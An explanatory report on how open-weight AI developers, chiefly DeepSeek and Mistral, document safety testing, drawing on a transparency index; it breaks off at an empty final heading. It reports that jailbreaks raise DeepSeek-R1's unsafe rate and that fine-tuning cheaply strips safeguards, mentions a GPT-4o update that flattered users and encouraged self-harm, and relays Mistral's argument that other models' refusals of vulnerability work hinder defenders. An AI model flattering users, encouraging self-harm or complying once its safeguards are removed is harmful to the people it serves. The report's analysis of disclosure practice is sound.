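# Limited safety documentation from open-weight AI developers: what is disclosed, what is withheld, and the arguments on each side

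## Open-weight release and the documents that come with it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Developers normally publish the weights with an announcement, a page of instructions and test scores, and sometimes a long report. The amount of safety information in these documents varies widely, and many developers publish little about how they tested a model for harm, what the tests found, or why they judged the release acceptable.

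Whether a model is safe, whether its developer tested it, and whether the developer published the results are separate questions, and the answer to one settles very little about the others. A small model could be harmless and come with no safety documentation. DeepSeek published detailed safety results for its R1 model, and some of them were bad.

### Weights, base models and instruction-tuned models

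A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training sets the values of the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has about 117 billion parameters. They fill a file of roughly 65 gigabytes and fit on a single data-centre graphics processor.

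People often call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the term usually overstates what the developer has shared, because nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and code.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most chatbots. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training.

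*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, the base version scored 87.1% and the tuned version 88.5%. On IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the score rose from 58.6% to 86.1%. These scores suggest that the model had nearly all of its exam knowledge before post-training began. If some of a model's knowledge is hazardous, refusal training leaves it in place. A developer who measures the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, only on the tuned version therefore learns nothing about the base version, which may be available on the same download page.

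### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Running a large model takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run DeepSeek's V3 cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Many people therefore use a hosted service, where the developer or another company runs the model on its own machines and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (an API). The paper notes that such an interface can hide extra layers, including content filters, and that the host can change the underlying model without notice.

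One common layer is a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and that the main model's operator can switch on or off. DeepSeek uses one in its own service, which first compares each user's query with a list of keywords. If there is a match, the service sends the query and R1's answer to V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and retracts the exchange if V3 finds a violation. R1's downloadable weights don't include this system, but DeepSeek published the full review instructions and advised other companies to build something similar.

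DeepSeek also measured how much difference the filter makes. Its staff wrote 560 test questions in Chinese, covering 28 kinds of harm, and translated them into English. They gave the model all 1,120 questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the answers as safe, unsafe or refused. Then they repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, with jailbreaks |
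|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Model with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

Under jailbreaks, the hosted system did well mainly because it refused almost every request. Both 85.9% and 4.3% are accurate figures for something called "DeepSeek-R1", but only 85.9% describes the model people download. Comparisons with closed models need the same care, since DeepSeek could test other companies' models only with any filters those companies run.

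### What a developer loses at release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the main controls a company keeps when it hosts its model: the company can monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, revoke access, investigate abuse, update safeguards and shut the model down. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these controls over that copy. Documentation then has to serve purposes that it does not have to serve for a hosted model, for three reasons.

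Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The other model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. A safety report that appears after the weights can still warn people, but it can't inform the decision to release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release therefore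 matters more. Some developers now extend that period. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, describes how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came last.

Users can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack the best tamper-resistant safeguards, the safeguards last for a few hundred steps of fine-tuning at most, and that even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither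 the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards. However, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can remove them and upload the resulting model for everyone else. A test of the model as released therefore covers only one of the versions that the release makes possible. Testing more of them requires tampering evaluations, which examine how a model behaves after someone has modified its weights to remove safeguards or add harmful skills.

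The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use after release, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to a user. Downstream deployers, the people and companies who build products on someone else's model, have to catch problems instead. OpenAI warned these deployers that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. Deployers who don't know what the developer tested have to repeat the tests or guess.

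The contrast with hosted models is less clear-cut in practice. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and that customers have overridden safety training that way too. Open weights also let outsiders run tests that a hosted service would not allow.

### The usual documents

An announcement is a blog post or press release about what the model is good at. A model card is a short document issued with a model that describes its uses, performance and limits. A technical report is a longer paper, mostly about design, training and test scores. A system card is a longer release document that covers safety tests, safeguards and the reasoning behind the release decision. A safety framework is a developer's published policy, not specific to any one model, on which risks it tests for and what results would stop or change a release. METR's *Common Elements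 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one.

Developers use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) groups both under the term "model reports". OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build the systems around the model, but the document contains the kind of safety testing expected in a system card. A developer can also fill in every heading of the 2019 model card template without publishing a safety test, because the template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations (*EvalCards*, 2025).

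A framework is a promise about models in general and does not show that the developer kept it for a particular model. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta had a published framework in 2025 but released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against it.

Developers also publish these documents at different times. DeepSeek released R1 and a first paper in January 2025. The version published in *Nature* that September included more about the model's safety, which the company added in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Some of the benchmark figures in the safety appendix date from April, three months after the weights were released. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. In his blog post *Inkling*, Willison (2026) called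 the model card "much shorter" than he had come to expect from American developers. Two weeks later, the company published a separate post about how it had assessed the model's risks. Because of these delays, a claim that a developer disclosed nothing should specify which documents were checked and when.

### What a full safety account would contain

No standard settles this for every kind of risk. The closest is McCaslin and colleagues' checklist, which covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The checklist and the better release documents together suggest seven elements.

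- The risks considered, with some account of who might cause the harm and how the model would help. Readers can then see which risks the developer left out.
- The tests and their methods. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. For each one, McCaslin and colleagues want the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, and a human or other baseline for comparison.
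- Results before and after safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. For open weights the result without safeguards is the more important one, and the account should include a tampering evaluation.
- Outside testers: who they were, what access they had and what they found. Much of their work is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully.
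- Data filtering, meaning what the developer removed from the training data. OpenAI reported that it filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds for one model and fails for another.
- Release thresholds, or what result would have stopped the release. Tse and colleagues argue that the bar should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model of the same ability, since the developer cannot add controls later.
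- Known failures. DeepSeek reported, for example, that R1 readily wrote out copyrighted song lyrics on request.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give any details that could help an attacker to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement instead of the details. They also stress that their checklist grades how well a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could therefore score well by thoroughly describing a weak test.

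### Four situations behind a missing or partial result

Suppose a deployer wants to know if a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. The developer may never have run the test, may have run it but not published the result, may have published the result without the method, or may have published both.

gpt-oss is a case of both, and so is R1's jailbreak test. A reader can see what DeepSeek did, think the grading too lenient or the questions too easy, and argue with the conclusion.

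*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines' post on Inkling, names the areas the company tested and four outside organisations that tested the model before release. It also describes a study in which the company fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests. It reports that the results were "in line with other open-weight models", but gives no scores. This is much more useful than no disclosure, because readers know what the company looked for and whom to ask. But they cannot tell which models it used for comparison, or how large a difference would still have counted as "in line".

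Evidence about tests that a developer ran but did not publish is naturally poor. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of severe risks but had not released it. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the company seems to know what the evaluation covered. If the report is right, readers could not have told from DeepSeek's public documents whether the company had done such an evaluation.

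When a developer's documents do not mention a test, readers cannot tell whether the developer never ran it or ran it and did not disclose it. Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" of a technique in their survey of developers' documents does not mean that the developer did not use it.

When a company publishes most of its safety results, a gap is weak evidence that suggests it skipped the test or disliked the result, but a gap adds almost no information when the company publishes almost nothing about safety. Disclosure habits may also differ by country. Chang and Hsiao report that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising, while Chinese firms avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors may turn against a model that looks dangerous. If that is right, a reader who assumes an unreported test was never run will be wrong more often about Chinese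 developers than about American ones.

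## What Mistral publishes about the safety of its models

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former Google and Meta employees, releases both open-weight and closed models. It released its first model without mentioning safety, but its October 2026 announcement of its largest model included a refusal rate and a chart of how rival models compared.

### The 2023 release and Röttger's complaint

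In September 2023 Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter without explanation. A magnet link lets file-sharing software download a file from anyone who already has a copy. As 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, nobody can remove such a file from the internet while even one person keeps sharing it.

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions and the model's answers. Across his list and 404 Media's own tests, the model gave advice on murder, suicide and racial segregation.

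Röttger's main complaint, though, was about what Mistral had left out of its announcement. He told 404 Media that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms", and that he could not tell whether the company had run no safety tests or had decided not to release them. He thought that if Mistral had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start, especially since it was presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety as a priority.

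After Röttger posted about the answers, Mistral added a note to its release page describing the instruction-tuned version as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism." The company added a similar line on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights. This addressed part of the complaint, because people who downloaded the model now knew that they would have to supply their own moderation, but it gave them little idea of how the model behaved. When 404 Media asked how to attack a woman in the street, the model listed seven steps, but when asked how to beat one's wife, it refused and suggested a therapist. Only a test could have shown how many requests the model would refuse.

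Mistral argued for openness at the time on the grounds that public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws. Röttger's list was an audit of this kind, but it came after the model had already spread.

### "Not tuned for safety"

By October 2025, Mistral was making the same point about its open models in general. *Model weights*, a page on its documentation site, described both the base and the instruction-tuned models as "not tuned for safety". The company said this was because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. It referred anyone who wanted a safer model to a tutorial on guardrails.

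Röttger had asked for this kind of explicit statement, and a deployer can act on it. But it describes the models' training and does not report how often they complied with harmful requests or on which subjects. The same page lists the memory needed to run each of more than twenty models.

A company's decision to skip safety tuning could also explain why it publishes no refusal rates, since it would expect them to be low. That decision is a poor explanation for a missing dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model can have hazardous knowledge with or without refusal training.

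Mistral has sometimes not supplied safety information to companies that distribute its models. Microsoft Azure's *Mistral Large 24.11*, a catalogue entry for a model from November 2024, has fields for safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations, and each contains the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information." The fields for performance evaluations and an acceptable use policy contain the same sentence, so Mistral may simply not have filled in Microsoft's form.

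### Training data

A full safety account includes whether the developer removed hazardous material from its training data. Mistral's general policy rules out disclosing this. Mistral AI wrote on its help site in 2025, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." It also keeps its training code and methods proprietary.

The company has since made at least one exception. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the three versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model that reached the EU market in December 2025. The summary follows a form that EU law now requires. According to it, Mistral derived Ministral 3 8B from an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1. It also has a section on the types and overall size of the training data. The blanket statement on the help site is therefore no longer quite accurate, but deployers can't learn from this summary what Mistral filtered out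 of the data for its large models.

### The Stanford marks for Mistral Medium 3

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads an index that gives AI companies a point for each kind of information they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* sets out the marks for Mistral Medium 3, a model from May 2025, with the reason for each. The lines that bear most on safety are these:

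| What the index asks for | Mark | What would have earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Risks the developer considered | 0 | A complete list |
| Results of risk evaluations, published at release | 0 | Clear figures for most of the listed risks |
| Outside evaluators before release | 0 | Their names and terms, or a statement that there were none |
| Parties under contract to evaluate risks | 0 | How many of each type, or a statement that there were none |
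| Effect of safety measures added in post-training | 0 | Risk results before and after, or a statement that the developer takes no such measures |
| Risk thresholds | 0 | The thresholds, or a statement that the developer uses none |
| Results of capability evaluations, published at release | 1 | Clear figures for several capabilities |

Mistral earned the capability point easily, with scores on fourteen benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, knowledge and images, along with human comparisons against rival models.

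On four of the six lines where Mistral scored zero, it could have earned the point by stating that it had done nothing. For example, "no outside organisation evaluated this model" would have been enough for the line on outside evaluators. The zeros therefore mean that Mistral didn't say whether it ran the tests, and both possibilities Röttger raised in 2023 were still open two years later.

Under the same rule, Mistral gained three transparency points from a policy that discourages outsiders from testing its service. Its terms of service forbid users to carry out vulnerability or penetration testing on its products. Stanford CRFM took this as a clear disclosure that Mistral had no bug bounty, no process for reporting flaws and no legal protection for good-faith researchers, and awarded one point for each.

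The zeros also leave out some relevant material that was too general to count. Mistral had publicly committed to stress-testing its models throughout development for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material. This commitment earned no credit on the index's line about matching safety measures to risks, because Mistral described no particular measure. Mistral did earn a point for the protections it offered developers who build on its models, including an API setting that adds safety instructions before the user's text. Someone running a downloaded model can also add such instructions, but can remove them just as easily.

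Medium 3 was not an open-weight model, so its Stanford CRFM scores can't show that releasing weights leads a company to disclose less. CRFM gave it zero for open weights, and Mistral's terms of service described model weights as highly confidential. The scores are still good evidence of how Mistral documented an important product in 2025.

### Large 3 and Medium 3.5

Information about Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025, is spread across several sites. The documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), has a short technical description. The model card on Hugging Face, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, has a section on known limitations. The first one listed is about performance, that dedicated reasoning models can do better on strict reasoning tasks. A third page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, is on the company's legal site and offers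 a zip file of documentation that someone who checked only the model card would miss.

Third parties have made this kind of mistake. The European Open Source AI Index describes Large 3's model card as mainly about inference (running the model). That may be fair, but the accompanying link leads to the card for a model by another company, MiniMax.

Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 on 29 April 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, the legal site's page for the whole Medium family. Unlike Medium 3, it came with downloadable weights. Its Hugging Face card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, gives the model's size, recommended settings, benchmark scores (77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs) and many lines of sample code. It reports no safety tests. The word "safety" appears once, in a sample settings file for Mistral's coding agent, where the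 value is "neutral". The closest thing to a rule on use is a line in the licence section that prohibits violating anyone's rights.

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, published a page titled *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*. It presents the sentence "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls" as an excerpt from Mistral's Medium 3.5 model card. The sentence does not appear in the card on Hugging Face. ConductAtlas was tracking a different card, on Mistral's documentation site, and later summarised that card as a list of specifications, access points, prices and licence terms. ConductAtlas also explains in a note that it paraphrased the wording and inferred the division of responsibility partly from what such cards usually contain, so the quotation is not reliable evidence of Mistral's wording.

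It is a fair guess that Mistral considers moderation the users' job, since it leaves its open models untuned so that users can "refine moderation" themselves. The 2025 documentation page is the better source for this because Mistral wrote it.

### Shieldstral

In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced a guard model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor. Mistral had previously offered moderation through its API, but deployers can download Shieldstral and run it on their own machines with whichever main model they use.

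Most guard models learn a fixed list of harm categories in training, so a deployer with different rules has to retrain them. With Shieldstral the deployer writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. Each request has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, the question, and the text or image to judge. The model computes a raw score for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and a standard formula converts the two into a probability:

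probability of yes = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a result of about 0.88. A deployer would block that text with a threshold of 0.5 but allow it with a threshold of 0.95. Mistral AI argues that deployers need to choose their own threshold because the same content can be acceptable in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

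Mistral explained its training method in some detail. Public safety datasets label harm in incompatible ways, so the company converted them all into the three-part format and varied the wording. It also built sets of policies that are easy to confuse, then used a language model to rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one. This trained Shieldstral to distinguish between similar policies. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size in tests of text safety, refusal detection and adaptation to new policies. It also says it kept all the test examples out of the training data. A technical report accompanies the model.

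Mistral wrote much more about the Shieldstral filter than it did about safety in the Medium 3.5 card. Shieldstral's accuracy at recognising harmful text does not indicate how often Medium 3.5 or any other model produces it. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will leave the filter out.

### Large 4: from preview to weights

On 6 October 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a public preview of the company's largest model, which has about a trillion parameters. Anyone could use the model through Mistral's API, and the weights were to follow by the end of the month. In the meantime, the company wrote, it was red-teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities", who had access to a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

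Testing a version with fewer safeguards is sensible for an open-weight model, because it is a better guide than the ordinary preview to what an attacker could eventually have. The approach also resembles Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3.

However, Mistral announced the release date while red-teaming was still under way. Companies often miss announced dates, so Mistral may have been ready to postpone if the testers found something serious, but it did not say in the announcement what finding would cause a delay. Mistral promised to publish more benchmarks and details of the model's architecture and post-training methods before releasing the weights, but it did not include the red-teaming results in that promise.

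The model also changed during those weeks. The weights came out on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a command-line terminal, from 28% to 41%. If the partners tested only the preview, their findings apply to a weaker model than the one people can download. Even if they tested each new version, they had very little time for the last one.

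Stanciuc adds that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Mistral AI's release announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, does name some outside users. One of them, the consultancy Booz Allen, had tested the model on an internal benchmark for finding flaws in source code and praised its results and cost. This outside evaluation covers how useful the model is to defenders, but not how far it could help an attacker.

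Mistral published plenty about Large 4's hacking skills, but presented them as strengths. At the preview, it reported that the model solved 93% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of exercises from security competitions. The model also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it. Mistral pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the same test because they refused to do it, and argued that such refusals hinder people defending their own systems. A system card could list results like these under dangerous-capability evaluations, so Mistral did disclose something about dangerous cyber capabilities. The announcements show that Large 4 is very capable in this area, but not whether Mistral had set a level of capability that would have been too high to release.

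The table sets Mistral's two announcements against the seven elements of a full safety account.

| Element | Stated in the announcements | Left open by those statements |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | Malicious cyber requests | Whether Mistral considered biological, chemical or other serious harms |
| Tests and methods | Three named benchmarks for refusal; several tests of cyber skill | Number and wording of the refusal prompts; how Mistral graded the answers |
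| Results before and after safeguards | 96.6% average refusal with built-in guardrails | The rate after someone has fine-tuned the guardrails away |
| Outside testers | Security companies, partners and state authorities | Which of them looked for misuse, and what they found |
| Data filtering | Training from scratch, on data in more than 160 languages | Whether Mistral removed hazardous material |
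| Release thresholds | A release date, announced during testing | What result would have changed it |
| Known failures | By implication, about 3.4% of malicious requests not refused | Which requests, and how useful the answers were |

The model also has a documentation page, and the weights are on Hugging Face, where developers normally post a model card. Either page could fill some of these gaps, and such pages change. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) recorded that the documentation page still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon" on 9 October. Any claim that Mistral has withheld something about Large 4 therefore needs to be checked against those pages, and any technical report, on the day it is made.

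### Reading the 96.6%

The refusal figure is the most specific safety result in the release announcement. It is an average over the prompts about cyber misuse in three public benchmarks. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, and AgentHarm tests whether a model with access to tools will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. Mistral AI published this comparison, rounded to whole numbers:

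| Model | Average refusal |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

Mistral concluded that safety had "improved alongside capability" since the preview, and that Large 4 had the highest rate it had measured among open models.

If the 96.6% is the mean of the rates on three benchmarks, all three could be 96.6%, and the model would comply with roughly one malicious request in thirty, whatever the format. Two of the rates could also be 100% and the third 89.8%. If the 89.8% came from AgentHarm, the model would refuse every harmful question in a chat but go along with about one in ten harmful tasks when it has tools to carry them out. That would be much more worrying for a model that Mistral sells mainly for agentic coding and security work.

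The number of prompts also matters. If one of the benchmarks had only ten prompts about cyber misuse and Mistral ran each of them once, one changed answer would move that benchmark's rate by 10 percentage points and the overall mean by 3.3.

Under the same assumptions, the model failed at most one of the ten prompts, because two failures would cap the mean at 93.3% even with perfect scores on the other two benchmarks. One failure would require the other two to average 99.9%, which is possible only if one of them has several hundred cyber prompts. Most likely, the model refused all ten and the other two benchmarks average about 94.9%. One different answer among the ten would have lowered the overall figure to 93.3%, just below Kimi K3's.

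On these assumptions, Mistral's lead over Kimi K3 and its improvement since the preview are both smaller than the effect of one answer. But the gap to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 46 points, is far too large for a handful of answers to explain.

Mistral may instead have pooled all the prompts and counted the refusals, which can give a different number. For example, suppose three benchmarks have 10, 50 and 140 cyber prompts, and a model refuses all of them except one in the smallest benchmark. The mean of the three refusal rates is 96.7%, but the pooled rate is 99.5% (199 of 200 prompts).

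Mistral could resolve most of this by publishing a small table that lists, for each benchmark, the number of cyber prompts, the number of times it ran each one, and the number of refusals. With the same numbers for Kimi K3 and the preview version, readers could tell whether the differences between them are meaningful.

It is unclear whether the prompts behind this figure were plain requests or had jailbreaks added. This could be the most important missing detail, given how much worse DeepSeek's R1 did under jailbreaks. Mistral attributes the result to "built-in guardrails", which suggests that it tested the weights alone. But its remark about giving partners "reduced moderation" implies that the preview ran with some moderation, and a filter on Mistral's servers would not be part of the download. Large 4 may also refuse more often in some of its three reasoning modes (low, medium and high)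 than in others.

The refusal chart also omits two open models that outscored Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an outside ranking of how well models find, reproduce and patch software flaws. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56%, compared with 51% for Large 4. The chart uses the older DeepSeek-V4-Pro to represent DeepSeek. A defender choosing between the most capable open models therefore can't use the chart to compare how they handle malicious requests.

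Mistral wants Large 4 to help defenders reproduce real vulnerabilities and to refuse attackers who ask for much the same thing. Often the two requests differ only in their stated purpose, and an attacker can claim to be testing their own company's network. Even a complete set of benchmark results would leave it unclear how the model handles such lies, because benchmark prompts tend to be open about their harmful aim, which makes them fairly easy to refuse. To find out, testers would need pairs of requests for the same technical help, one that admits a harmful purpose and one that hides it behind a cover story.

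## Surveys of what open-weight developers disclose

Mistral's thin safety documentation is fairly typical of open-weight developers. Since 2025, four surveys have used different methods to examine what these developers publish. One found that open-weight developers, as a group, disclose more than closed ones. Two found that very few open-weight developers report testing what happens after someone modifies the weights, and the fourth found that the safety wording in a model card depends mainly on which company wrote it. The first finding is compatible with the others because most of what that survey counts has nothing to do with safety tests.

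### The transparency index

The marks for Mistral Medium 3 come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 13 companies. It scored one flagship model per company, chosen as of May 2025, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers independently marked every model on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their marks or add information, which raised the scores by 9.7 points on average.

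The totals below come from the paper and the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The last column adds the points from two groups of five indicators, one on risks and one on safety measures in the model itself.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Total (of 100) | Risks and safety measures (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 9 |
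| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | 1 |
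| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 0 |

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's mean of 37 in 2023. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history.

Much of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine as they were. They also made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. The scores of the nine companies that appear in both years fell by only about five or six points on average. Among them, IBM gained 31 points, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

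Mistral's score fell for at least two reasons besides a change of attitude. The researchers scored Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 2024 and a closed model in 2025. Mistral also wrote its own report for the index in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies seem to score much lower when they don't write their own reports. Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted prepared one, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. For six others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Part of the reason is that a company can use its report to publish new information. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. But secretive companies are also less likely to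 take part, so reporting alone doesn't explain the gap. Meta wrote a report and scored only 31.

The sample also leaves out some important open-weight developers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, did not reply to the researchers, and Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. Google and OpenAI are in the index, but for closed models, so their scores don't measure how well they documented Gemma or gpt-oss.

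### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

The five open-weight developers averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones. Wan and colleagues found that open-weight developers had the higher average in all three editions, but they warn that releasing weights does not guarantee transparency.

That warning could be stronger, because IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers average 30, which is below the closed developers' average. The open-weight median is also lower, at 32 compared with 37 for closed developers.

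Selling to businesses may affect disclosure more than releasing weights does. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release weights, sell mainly to other companies, and so does Writer, which keeps its weights closed and came second in the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Among the nine companies in the index that don't sell mainly to businesses, the three open-weight developers average 30 and the six closed ones average 28. Among the four that do, the two open-weight developers average about 81 and the two closed ones about 56, but four companies are very little evidence.

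Open-weight developers also earn some points almost automatically. One is for making the weights public. Four more are for disclosing basic facts about the model, such as its size, its architecture and the models it derives from, and a developer has little reason to hide most of these once anyone can inspect the files. A sixth is for disclosing the size of the training data, which four of the five open-weight developers did. Open-weight developers averaged 5 of these six points and closed developers 0.6, which accounts for over four points of the 15-point gap between the groups. This information helps people who want to run or study a model, but none of it covers safety testing.

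On the ten indicators about risks and safety measures, open-weight developers averaged 3.6 points and closed developers 3.4. IBM and AI21 Labs again account for most of the open-weight group's points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues call arguably the most prominent open-weight developers of 2025, earned three points in total, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned seven each. One of the ten indicators covers how a company prevents theft of its weights, which hardly matters for a model that anyone can download, but leaving it out would not change the overall pattern.

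Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities at release. Only four published tests of risks at release: two open developers (AI21 Labs and IBM) and two closed ones (Anthropic and OpenAI). IBM was the only one to supply the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

IBM earned the point by publishing seven scores from the ATTAQ test, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. A reader can compare these with another model's scores on the same test. However, the scores are labeled Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship. They also describe how a model behaves before anyone has tampered with it.

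Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Tse and colleagues pointed out in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models, so even the published thresholds may have been written for hosted models.

### Reports of tests on modified weights

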